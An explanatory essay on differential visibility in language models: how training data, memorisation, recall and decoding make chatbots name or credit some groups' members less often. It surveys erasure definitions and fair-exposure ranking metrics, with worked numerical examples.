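# Differential visibility as a harm: whose work language models recognise, credit and recommend

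## How a language model comes to name a person, or not

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) observe in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that people increasingly use these systems as sources of knowledge. Often they want to know who works on a subject, who wrote an essay or whom to ring for a quote. Differential visibility is a difference between social groups in how often a model brings up their members' names or work, relative to a stated baseline, and it can occur even when the model writes nothing unkind about anyone.

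Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot for five experts on chestnut blight, the fungal disease that all but wiped out the American chestnut. The chatbot's list leaves out a plant pathologist who has spent forty years studying the disease in a government laboratory. Rossiter (1993) used the example of such a pathologist in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science* and wondered how famous she ought to be, given that specialists around the world might know her while her own town does not.

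Her absence could have several causes. Perhaps hardly anyone has written about her. Perhaps the training text did mention her, but the model retained too little of it to produce her name. If the chatbot searched the web before answering, the search may have returned other people's pages. Or the model could have named her and wrote down better-known people instead. (It's also possible that nothing went wrong, since a list of five has to leave people out.)

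### The text that people wrote

Whether a language model names a person depends first on its training text, which includes web pages, books, news, encyclopedias and scientific papers. People wrote nearly all of it, and they give credit unevenly.

In 1968 the sociologist Robert K. Merton named one form of this unevenness the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown scientists too little for comparable ones. Merton thought their testimony worth something because the bias they described favoured them. His own paper was an awkward example of the effect, since he later admitted, and repeated in the 1988 sequel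 *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's material that the original paper should have carried her name as well as his.

To show that fame attracts the credit, one has to hold the work constant, so Merton looked at joint papers and at discoveries that two people made independently. In the sequel, he describes two fully collaborative papers that the geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published back to back in the same journal issue, alternating the order of their names. The paper with Hubby's name first collected about 310 citations, while the one with Lewontin's name first collected 525. Lewontin was much better known than Hubby among the population geneticists who read the papers, and the pair considered this a clear-cut Matthew effect. Fame may not explain the whole difference, though, because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's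 reported what the method had found, and readers may prefer to cite findings.

Merton thought the effect did some good as well as harm. He noted that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, so a famous name on a paper helped readers notice new work they would otherwise have missed. A chatbot that names famous experts could be defended in the same way, because users can easily check those experts' standing.

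Rossiter took up the other half of the verse, about those who have little and lose it. Her article collects cases of women scientists whom colleagues and historians ignored, denied credit or dropped from sight. She named the pattern the Matilda effect, after the nineteenth-century suffragist Matilda J. Gage. One of her cases is Nettie Stevens of Bryn Mawr College, who discovered in 1905 that chromosomes determine sex, as did Edwin B. Wilson of Columbia University that same year. Textbooks credited Wilson, and so did the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, a standard reference work that included just 25 women among its roughly 2,000 entries.

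Rossiter chose cases that fit the Matilda effect, so they show that it happens but give little indication of how often. In a newer, large-scale study, *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry*, Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière (2025) placed the first names of authors on US-affiliated papers from 2010 to 2019 on a scale from feminine to masculine, then compared the share of citations and the share of papers for each part of the scale. Only unambiguously masculine names had a larger share of citations than of papers. Feminine, neutral and moderately masculine names all had a smaller share. The comparison adjusts for the number of papers but not their merit, and several older studies found no citation gap between men and women, so the size of any present-day Matilda effect in citations remains uncertain.

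A language model learns from the record as it stands. If most books credit Wilson, most of the text pushes the model towards writing "Wilson", regardless of what happened in 1905.

### What the model retains

During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Because this process doesn't create a database of people, the model retains a fact about the pathologist only to the extent that these adjustments together make it likely to produce that fact.

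*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), gives several reasons why models learn rare names poorly. During training, a fact's expected effect on the model's parameters is proportional to how often the fact occurs. Someone who appears in 10,000 documents therefore has about a thousand times the effect of someone who appears in ten, and updates from more common material can overwrite what the model learned about the rarer person. Rare facts also share parameters with common ones and suffer more from the interference. Tokenisers, which split text into the fragments a model reads, tend to keep common English words whole but break rare names, and words from languages with little text online, into many pieces that are harder to learn as a unit.

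A model can work out some facts that it has not memorised. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) explains a distinction, due to the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which do not. A model can learn to tell which of two decimals is larger without having seen that pair before. No rule implies that Stephen King published *The Shining* in 1977, so a model has to learn that through repetition. Who studies chestnut blight is also an arbitrary fact.

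Kalai and Vempala also proved a lower bound on how often a model will make things up. Take N training documents, each containing one statement, and let μ be the number of statements that occur exactly once, divided by N. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements among those the model generates is at least

μ − CE − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

Here CE is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies of the statements it groups together, and m grows as false statements increasingly outnumber true ones. Suppose a million documents include 200,000 statements that each appear only once. For a perfectly calibrated model and a large m, at 95 percent confidence, the last term subtracts only about half a percentage point, so at least 19 percent of what the model generates will be false. The intuition is that when many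 facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a calibrated model spreads probability over unseen statements without being able to tell which of them are true.

The theorem makes strong assumptions, among them that the training text contains no falsehoods and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It also concerns unprompted generation, whereas companies train chatbots further to decline questions they cannot answer. It still explains why models invent facts about obscure people as well as leaving them out.

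Most people are obscure by this standard. *LMEnt* (2025) grouped the entities in Wikipedia by how often hyperlinks point to them, and 99.7 percent fell below the top tier. Most scientists have no Wikipedia page at all. Obscurity varies by social group when some groups are mentioned in less text than others. Badhe and colleagues report that models recall people and events from the Global North more accurately than comparable ones from elsewhere, and that the loss of accuracy is greater for communities whose historical records were digitised late or unevenly.

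### From memory to the answer

A model that has stored a fact may still fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with 13 models that included GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They tested storage by giving each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and checking whether it could supply the rest. They tested recall by asking about the fact in ordinary questions, without the passage.

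The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, and rarity made little difference. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-visited fifth. Rarity affected recall more. Of the facts it had stored, the model could directly recall 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Letting it generate reasoning before it answered cut this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

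Most of the models also did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text, asking for what the passage mentions first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts in the forward direction and 74 percent in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model had stored the association but had trouble producing it. Calderon and colleagues did not test requests for experts, but a biography usually gives the name before the field, which would make "who studies chestnut blight?" a reverse question. If that's right, a model might never name the pathologist in response, even if it could describe her correctly when given her name.

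Whether a chatbot answers at all can also depend on how familiar a name is. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found internal features (patterns of activity with an interpretable meaning) that represent "can't answer" and seem to be on by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that switch them off. If the name is unfamiliar, they stay on and the chatbot declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for an unfamiliar name, the model picked a sport for that person more or less at random.

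The team then asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, and it declined. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a far better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Merton's laureates described much the same pattern, in which well-known scientists get credit for other people's work while lesser-known ones go uncredited. These are only two prompts on one small model, and the team says that its tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tries.

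Retrieval lets a model answer from documents found by a search rather than from memory. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare subjects, uses retrieval because models tend to confuse rare facts with popular ones they have stored. If the search finds a single staff page about the pathologist, that may be enough for the model to name her, even though forty years of thin coverage was not. But she then depends on the search engine's ranking, and the model still has to choose from the results.

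That choice narrows things further. When Kirsten and colleagues had models write about a famous physicist, 100 times over, the models named only about 6 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, and Einstein most often. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, given how much of Wikipedia the strongest models store. Nor is Einstein a wrong answer to that request. The narrowing only becomes visible across many answers. (Rossiter's article happens to open with Marian Smoluchowski, who worked on Brownian motion at about the same time as Einstein, and whose near-obscurity the mathematician Mark Kac blamed on Einstein's fame.)

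Part of the cause is how chatbots generate text. They commonly pick each fragment from among the most probable candidates and discard the rest, and Badhe and colleagues point out that the discards may include a correct but rare name. It is harder to show that models favour fame itself. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test in which all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. In every model family, correctness correlated negatively with the popularity of the chosen option, with correlations ranging from −0.76 to −0.95. The test's design produces some of this correlation, because any wrong answer, even a random one, is more popular than the right one.

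Merton used the phrase "the 41st chair" for the position of people who miss out when places are scarce. The French Academy limited itself to forty members, so it left out Descartes, Molière and Proust. A list of five experts also leaves people out, and if a chatbot gives much the same five names to everyone who asks, it leaves out the same people every time.

### Two kinds of harm, and what tests of stereotyping measure

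Research on fairness in AI distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocative harm withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or a contract. Representational harm affects how others depict and understand a person or group, and that person's or group's social standing. The chestnut list could cause either. A company that hires a consultant from the list never considers the pathologist, and she loses a fee. A student who reads it may get a mistaken idea of what sort of person studies tree diseases, even though nobody has lost money.

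Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, note that researchers have put far more work into allocation than representation, partly because allocation is easier to count, as when a bank approves or refuses a loan. The familiar ways to study representation are to look for demeaning or stereotyped content, or to compare the traits that a system attaches to different groups. Engelmann and Susser list the absence of any representation as a separate type of harm.

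Two widely used benchmarks show how the familiar approaches work. StereoSet, from 2021, gives a model sentences such as "Girls tend to be more *blank* than boys" with three candidate words: one that fits the stereotype ("soft"), one that goes against it ("determined") and one that makes no sense ("fish"). The bias score is the share of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped word than to its opposite, and 50 percent is ideal. The nonsense word tests whether the model can handle the language at all. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, from 2022, uses short stories. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a ride on a phone, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. The story doesn't say, so the right answer is that it can't be known, and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. A second version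 adds the missing fact, sometimes against the stereotype, to test whether the model uses it.

In both tests, the girls and the grandfather are already in the text, and the score depends on what the model associates with them. A model could score a perfect 50 percent on StereoSet and answer every BBQ question correctly, yet never name a woman when somebody asks for five experts on chestnut blight. Detecting this requires a test in which the model supplies the names itself, such as an audit of expert lists or a check on whether it credits a quotation's author.

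## How being overlooked differs from being stereotyped

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models credit quotations to the right people. Berman, Chang and colleagues compare their test with StereoSet, BBQ and similar benchmarks, and write that in their own, "harms surface through *differential visibility* rather than through stereotypes or inaccuracies". Measuring differential visibility requires specifying whose visibility is at stake, in which outputs, and compared with what.

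### A definition precise enough to measure

Differential visibility concerns real people from two or more social groups. A model makes a person visible when it names them or credits their work. Mentions and people need to be counted separately, because a chatbot that put Marie Curie on every list of physicists would give women a steady share of the names without making any other woman in physics visible.

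A model may name people freely in reply to one request and leave the same people out in reply to another. For example, it may omit them from lists of experts but name them when asked about quotations. Any claim about differential visibility therefore applies to a particular model and set of requests.

Then there is the baseline. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that women make up 30 percent of specialists in chestnut blight, but only 12 percent of the names a chatbot gives to journalists who ask for one. Dividing each group's share of the names by its share of the specialists gives:

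women: 12 / 30 = 0.4

men: 88 / 70 ≈ 1.26

Both ratios would be 1 if the names followed the baseline, and the gap between the ratios is the differential visibility. With another baseline, such as the people who wrote the most-cited papers on the disease, the same lists might show a smaller gap or none. Berman and colleagues instead matched authors from different groups by fame, so their baseline was that a model should credit each group's quotations equally often.

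This arithmetic does not show that a gap is wrong. A gap in women's favour also counts as differential visibility, and showing that a gap in either direction harms anyone requires further argument.

The quoted sentence also separates visibility from inaccuracy a little too neatly, because errors can make people less visible. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example found on social media in September 2024, in which a user asked Claude and ChatGPT (versions unknown) to list three female researchers in deep learning. Both chatbots listed Yoshua Bengio, who is a man, in a place that should have gone to a woman. It seems better to count names regardless of why the model included or omitted them, and to claim only that differential visibility can occur without inaccuracy. Differential visibility and stereotyping can also each occur without the other.

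### Plenty of women, familiar descriptions

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b write personas and biographies for 63 occupations, including engineer, cook and pilot, using prompts that didn't mention gender. They collected 100 texts for each prompt, inferred each character's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mr.", and compared the results with 2024 US labour statistics.

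On average the models wrote about women more often than men, and in most occupations the share of women was higher than in the real workforce, even in jobs that men dominate. In jobs that women dominate, the share often reached 90 to 100 percent. Models from before 2024 tended to match men with male-dominated jobs, so the researchers suspect that developers intervened to raise the number of women. They could not confirm this because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini.

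A test that only counted women would have shown no harm to them. Mickel and her co-authors also examined the descriptions. They generated more texts until they had at least 100 for each gender in each occupation and prompt, then identified the words that were significantly more common for one gender. For engineers in GPT-4o-mini, those words included "empowered" and "young" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men.

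Next they ran the prompts again with the gender stated, asking for "a woman" or "a man" in the job, and made a second pair of word lists. To compare the lists they turned each word into a vector, a string of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. If S is a list from the prompts that left gender open, and W and M are the lists from the prompts that asked for women and men, the score is:

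score(S) = CH(S, W) − CH(S, M)

The Chamfer distance, CH(S, W), is the average distance from each word in S to its nearest word in W. A negative score means the words in S are closer to what the model writes when asked for a woman, and a positive score means they are closer to what it writes for a man.

The women's lists scored negative and the men's positive in every occupation and model compared. The average gap between the scores was wider for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-3.5. The newer model wrote about women more often and in more distinctly gendered language.

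The score doesn't show which of these words are stereotypes, so deciding that takes judgement. The easy cases include "yoga" and "empathy", which clustered around women, and "sports" and "basketball", which clustered around men. The researchers also count "awards" and "inspire" as harmful when they attach mainly to women, arguing that stories of inspiring individuals make success look like a matter of personal effort and hide the obstacles. That is more debatable, since a critic could reasonably call "awards" a compliment. The comparison also left out any occupation in which either gender had less than 10 percent of the texts, so the most lopsided jobs are missing.

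A larger limit is that the women in these biographies are invented, so no real engineer gained credit from the extra ones. The experiment shows that a model can raise the number of women without changing how it describes them. A chatbot could do the same with real people by filling half its expert lists with women and still calling each of them passionate and inspiring.

### A missing name

Berman and colleagues open their paper with an example of the reverse case. They gave GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, a quotation by Alice Walker, the Black American novelist who wrote *The Color Purple*, and asked it to briefly summarise the context. The model left out her name, but named her correctly when they asked directly who the author was. When they did the same with a quotation by another author, who has a similar number of Google results, the model gave the name in both answers.

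Omitting Walker's name does not attribute any trait to women or to Black people. It also does not require a false statement, since a sentence about the context of a quotation can be accurate without naming the author.

### Both failures in the same stories

Being overlooked and being stereotyped can also occur together. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short texts between August and November 2023 from five since-replaced models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts asked for stories about American classrooms, workplaces and relationships without mentioning race or gender. Half the prompts were neutral, and the other half described two characters in unequal positions, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

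The researchers estimated race from first names, mostly using Florida voter records, in which people state their own race. They then measured three things separately, including omission, which they calculated by dividing each group's share of the characters in neutral stories by its share of the US population, the same kind of ratio as in the chestnut example. The median ratios for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African names to 0.66 for Pacific Islander names, both in workplace stories. The ratios for White names were between 1.25 and 1.34.

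They measured subordination by dividing how often a group appeared in the weaker role by how often it appeared in the stronger one. To study stereotyping, they read a sample of the stories and coded the patterns they found. In one story, written by Claude 2.0, a star student called John tutors Maria, who has recently moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class even though Spanish is her native language.

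The counts of three common names in the classroom stories show how the measures fit together:

| Name | Neutral stories | As star student | As struggling student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |

Maria hardly appears in the classroom stories except as a character who is failing. Yet across all the stories she appears 14,494 times, slightly more than John's 14,159. A combined count would therefore miss her omission from the other stories, so a definition of differential visibility has to specify which outputs it covers.

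First names are a rough guide to race, and the people in this study are again invented. Still, the study gives fair reason not to treat the two failures as mutually exclusive. Liu and colleagues point out that stereotyping often brings a kind of erasure with it, because treating the members of a group as all alike leaves out their variety.

### Erasure in six parts

"Erasure" is the usual word in this literature for harm by absence. Liu and colleagues found that existing definitions were either too broad to guide measurement or too closely tied to one setting, such as the tagging of images. They proposed one with six parts. On their account, erasure is a de-emphasis of some target, in an output that ought to reflect certain knowledge, compared with an alternative that would do less to reproduce an undesirable pattern. The Walker case can be fitted to it as follows:

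| Part | What one has to specify | In the Walker case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Who or what loses emphasis | Walker, as the author of the quotation |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the loss | GPT-5.1's answer about the context |
| Base knowledge | What the output ought to reflect | The facts about the quotation, including who wrote it |
| Background conditions | The pattern that ought not to continue | A habit of leaving Black women's work uncredited |
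| Alternative | An output that continues the pattern less | An answer of the same length that names her |
| De-emphasis | How the output falls short of the alternative | It lacks her name |

The target could be Walker alone or Black women authors in general, since the definition allows for either. Liu and colleagues give the example of automatic meeting summaries that keep leaving out one employee's contributions. That employee may be a target of erasure even if the omissions have nothing to do with any social group.

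The base knowledge is harder to settle. GPT-5.1 could name Walker when asked, so it wasn't ignorant of the answer. But does a summary of a quotation's context have to include the author? The instructions allowed the model a single sentence, and a user might prefer to spend it on the date or the political moment. Berman and colleagues are careful here, and do not claim that either naming the author or leaving the name out is the correct answer. What weakens the defence from brevity is that the model found room for the other author's name under the same instructions. (It is only one pair of quotations, though, and the other may simply have been harder to explain without its author.)

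The moral significance of an omission depends on the background conditions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news story about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed tourists. An automatic summary left out every mention of nationality, including that the victims were Chilean and Chinese and that witnesses described the thieves as southern European. Information was lost, as it was with Walker, but the researchers could not identify a harmful pattern that the omission would continue, so they declined to call it erasure.

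For Walker, one candidate for the pattern is the failure to credit women that Rossiter documented. Rossiter's cases were scientists, however, so someone making the claim about a Black novelist ought to document the equivalent in publishing and criticism. The definition also permits a pattern in how language models have behaved before. Berman and colleagues found that, across many quotations, models left out Black women authors more often than white men of similar fame. This establishes that the pattern exists, but the definition's six parts leave its user to explain why the pattern should count as undesirable.

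Erasure may remain even when differential visibility is gone. Suppose OpenAI had changed GPT-5.1 so that it left out both authors' names. There would be no gap in visibility between them, but Walker would still get no credit for her words. On Liu's definition, one could still argue that this was erasure by comparing the answer with one that named her.

The two ideas also differ in how much evidence they need. Erasure can occur in a single answer, provided that one can specify all six parts. Differential visibility is a difference between rates, so identifying it requires more than one answer. The Walker example illustrates the failure, but it can't by itself show that GPT-5.1 treats groups differently.

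### Acts of speech and kinds of absence

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) analyse erasure using the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that people do things by speaking. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, and the request may have the effect that someone passes the salt. In the same way, they separate what a model does in an output from the effect on the world. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the representational harm is their effect, which they define as further entrenching a harmful social hierarchy.

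On their definition, a stereotyping act presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine". A demeaning act also sets a group apart and disempowers it, but doesn't suggest who the genuine members are. An erasing act makes a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, as when somebody denies that bisexuality is real.

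This works well for things a model writes but fits Walker badly. The taxonomy includes failing to recognise individuals or groups, but the sample sentence for that entry flatly denies that a group exists, and the other samples are also things somebody might say. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that erasure is hard to identify because it often involves a lack of representation, and that their scheme deals with particular behaviours rather than distributions, though they expect it could be adapted.

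In discussing this scheme, Liu and colleagues suggest that an empty answer could count as a better alternative to one that says some group doesn't exist. An empty answer would not be an improvement for Walker, because the complaint in her case is that she isn't mentioned.

Separating the act from its effects is still worthwhile. Differential visibility is a pattern in what models do, and an audit can measure it without showing that readers came to think less of anyone or that any author lost sales.

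Engelmann and Susser describe two kinds of harm by absence. A system may fail to represent a group at all, or it may depict the group with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, so that the first group's distinctive features are lost. Walker's case is neither, since GPT-5.1 can identify her and did not put anyone else's name in place of hers. Differential visibility is closer to the first kind, but it comes in degrees, with total absence as the extreme. Mickel and colleagues happened to find that extreme in GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1, which produced no non-binary characters in any of the 63 occupations.

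Depicting one group in the image of another misdescribes it, so this is closer to stereotyping than to being overlooked, and it takes a different test. Liu and colleagues describe work by Rida Qadri and colleagues that tested what models write about places for both absence and flattening. Qadri's team detected absence by counting how often travel recommendations mentioned a country. Detecting flattening required comparing how much of the descriptions was about culture and how much was about the economy.

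### Could omission be stereotyping by another route?

A model might leave women off a list of physicists because it associates physics with men. If so, a critic could argue that the omission is a case of stereotyping and doesn't need a separate category.

There is evidence for the mechanism, at least in older models. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name start-up founders, Nobel laureates and winners of the Oscars for best actor and actress. They distinguished three ways a gender gap could arise. A model may reproduce the real proportions in a field, distort them by following stereotyped associations, or follow a distribution someone deliberately imposed, for instance through guardrails.

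The questions about company founders were useful for studying associations because GPT-3.5 got about 95 percent of them wrong but always offered a name, so nearly all its answers were invented. The researchers again used word vectors to measure how close the words for each industry were to words such as "she" and "woman", then repeated the measurement with company names added. The closer the words were, the more often GPT-3.5 invented a female founder. In GPT-4 the link was weaker for industries, and it disappeared once company names were included. The critic is right that associations can steer which names a model produces, especially when it doesn't know the answer.

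Stereotyping is a harder explanation to apply to prizewinners. At its least random setting, GPT-3.5 failed to name 24.1 percent of the women who had won Nobel Prizes and 35.2 percent of the men. Most Nobel subjects are sciences, so an association of science with men predicts the opposite. For the Oscars, the model missed 37.5 percent of winning actresses and 29.2 percent of winning actors. But the question about actresses included the word "Actress", which already specified a woman, so a vague association between acting and men could hardly explain the omissions.

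Fame accounts for both results. The female laureates had on average 260 percent more Google results than the male ones, and the actresses had 17 percent fewer than the actors. Rhue and colleagues suggest that recent celebration of women's achievements may explain the female laureates' larger online presence. Search results are a crude measure of fame, women make up only about 5 percent of the laureates, and GPT-4 made so few mistakes on either prize that the gaps shrank to a couple of points or less. But the direction of GPT-3.5's results is enough to show that a model can overlook one gender more than the other without a matching stereotype.

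The Nobel laureates are also a case of differential visibility, in which men are the less visible group. Calling this erasure would be odd, because male laureates have no history of being ignored that the model could continue.

Even if the critic is right about a particular list, and the model omitted a woman purely because it associates physics with men, the omission and the stereotype are different harms with the same cause. The stereotype affects all women in physics, including the ones the model names, while the omission means that one physicist doesn't get a journalist's call. The two harms also need different remedies. Mickel and colleagues found gendered descriptions in models that wrote about women more often than men, so writing about women more often doesn't reliably remove the stereotype. And a model that made no association between gender and science could still leave out the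 chestnut pathologist, because people have written so little about her.

A better version of the objection is that an omission can spread a stereotype among readers even if no stereotype caused it. Somebody who sees five men on every list of physicists may conclude that physicists are men. This seems right, and for such lists the two harms overlap. But the reader has to see the names of the people who took the missing person's place. If an answer discusses a quotation from Walker without naming any author, Walker still goes uncredited, but the reader has nothing to generalise from.

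## What would count as a fair share of visibility

In the chestnut example, women made up 30 percent of the specialists but 12 percent of the names a chatbot gave to journalists. Whether 12 percent is unfair depends on what the share should have been, and there are several defensible answers. An auditor could compare it with women's share of the population, of the profession or of the profession's citations. Instead of comparing shares, the auditor could also test whether the chatbot treats equally famous men and women alike, or whether its answer changes when only the name on a piece of work changes.

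These baselines can differ widely. Goyanes, Domínguez-Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Gender gap in citations, h-index, and representation*, put women at nearly 44 percent of the world's university professors in 2020, but at only about 20 percent (0.255 women for each man) of the 21,509 highly cited authors they collected from Google Scholar. Kwiek (2026), in *Entering the Elite, But Remaining Outside Its Core?*, studied annual lists of the most-cited 2 percent of scientists and found that in 2024 women made up 26.88 percent of the bottom tenth of the list and 15.23 percent of the top tenth. If a fifth of the academics a chatbot names are women, that is less than half their share of professors, about their share of the highly cited Google Scholar authors, and more than their share of the top tenth of Kwiek's list.

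### Measuring exposure

Researchers who study search engines and job sites already have formulas for sharing out visibility. They start from the fact that people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of person i as

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) × v(j)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the system puts that person in position j, and v(j) is the position's weight, the fraction of users who look at it. They set v(j) to 1/log(1 + j). With logarithms to base 2, first place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. If a chatbot puts the pathologist third in a quarter of its lists and leaves her out of the rest, her exposure is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

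A group's exposure is the mean over its members:

Exposure(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ Exposure(i), summed over everyone in G

Demographic parity holds when two groups have the same mean. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, write it as a ratio, which is convenient because 1 then means parity:

DP = Exposure(women) / Exposure(men)

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six applicants for a programming job. Relevance here is the fraction of employers who would find an applicant suitable, and it is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the three men and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three women. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top. Their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, a ratio of 0.55, although the groups differ in average relevance by only 0.03. (The paper describes this as 30 percent less exposure for the women, which seems to be the difference between the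 two averages. As a proportion it is 45 percent less.)

Enforcing parity would close the gap, but parity ignores relevance altogether. Singh and Joachims point out that it would produce the same ranking if the women's relevance were close to zero, and employers would then find roughly every second applicant useless. An alternative is to make exposure proportional to relevance:

Exposure(women) / Relevance(women) = Exposure(men) / Relevance(men)

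Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the same idea to individuals. If a is the attention a person receives and r is their relevance, then a/r should be the same for everybody. On this principle, as Raj and Ekstrand put it, somebody who contributes 10 percent of the relevance should get about 10 percent of the exposure. A single ranking can rarely achieve this, because attention drops steeply from one place to the next even when relevance hardly changes. Biega and colleagues therefore add up both quantities over a series of rankings, l = 1 to m:

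Σₗ a₁(l) / Σₗ r₁(l) = Σₗ a₂(l) / Σₗ r₂(l), for any two people 1 and 2

Someone who gets less attention than she is due in one list can then move up in a later one.

All of this depends on having a good measure of relevance. Biega and colleagues use the system's own predictions as a stand-in for how much attention a person deserves. Five years later, *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) questioned that substitution and suggested that researchers had chosen relevance for convenience. Engineers designed relevance scores to put useful results first, and often infer the scores from clicks, which go mostly to results already near the top. A chatbot doesn't usually provide a relevance score for the people it names, so an auditor needs another measure, such as citations.

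### Why one answer is not enough

Someone using a chatbot cannot see the probabilities P(i, j), so an auditor has to estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting who appears where.

A single list of five names shows very little. Even if each place independently had a 30 percent chance of going to a woman, matching women's share of the specialists, about one list in six would be all men. If the chance were 12 percent, 53 percent of lists would be. With 200 lists, or 1,000 mentions, a measured share of 12 percent would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The real uncertainty could be larger, because names in the same list are not independent and rewording the question may bring up different people.

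In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) propose that items of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure, which is the average attention an item receives over repeated samples of the same query. A fixed ranking always fails this test, as would a chatbot that gave every journalist the same five names.

Diaz and colleagues consider each query separately to avoid a problem with adding up attention across different queries, as Biega's team does. With a combined total, a system could make up for leaving the pathologist off the chestnut lists by recommending her to people with potato blight, who have less use for her.

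Position weights from search engines may not fit chatbots, since a reader may well read all of a five-name list. The simplest choice is to give every place in the list a weight of 1, which makes exposure the average number of mentions per answer.

### One set of mentions, several verdicts

Now suppose there are 1,000 chestnut specialists, of whom 300 are women. The women have 20 percent of the field's citations, and 6 of the 50 most-cited specialists are women. The chatbot produces 1,000 mentions, all of people in the top 50, and 120 of those mentions are of women.

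| Baseline | Women | Men | Women relative to men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount | 120 mentions / 300 people = 0.40 | 880 / 700 = 1.26 | 0.32 |
| Citations | 120 mentions / 20% of citations = 6 per 1% | 880 / 80% = 11 per 1% | 0.55 |
| Top 50 | 120 mentions / 6 people = 20 | 880 / 44 = 20 | 1.0 |

The same chatbot answers look like severe under-representation, moderate under-representation or perfect equality, depending on the baseline. If the baseline were the general population, assumed to be half women, the ratio would be 0.14.

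The headcount ratio is a fair test if any specialist would do as an answer, so it suits "who works on chestnut blight?" better than "who made the most important discoveries about it?" It is also fair if the differences between specialists' records result from unfairness. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, links demographic parity to the view that measured performance does not reflect people's true effort. Biega and colleagues likewise suggest giving everyone equal attention when there is reason to suspect that a ranking is biased and no reliable way to correct it.

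Using the population as the baseline also holds the chatbot responsible for who became a plant pathologist. This baseline can make sense for fictional characters, whom the chatbot can invent freely, but it makes less sense for real experts, because the chatbot can only recommend people who entered the field.

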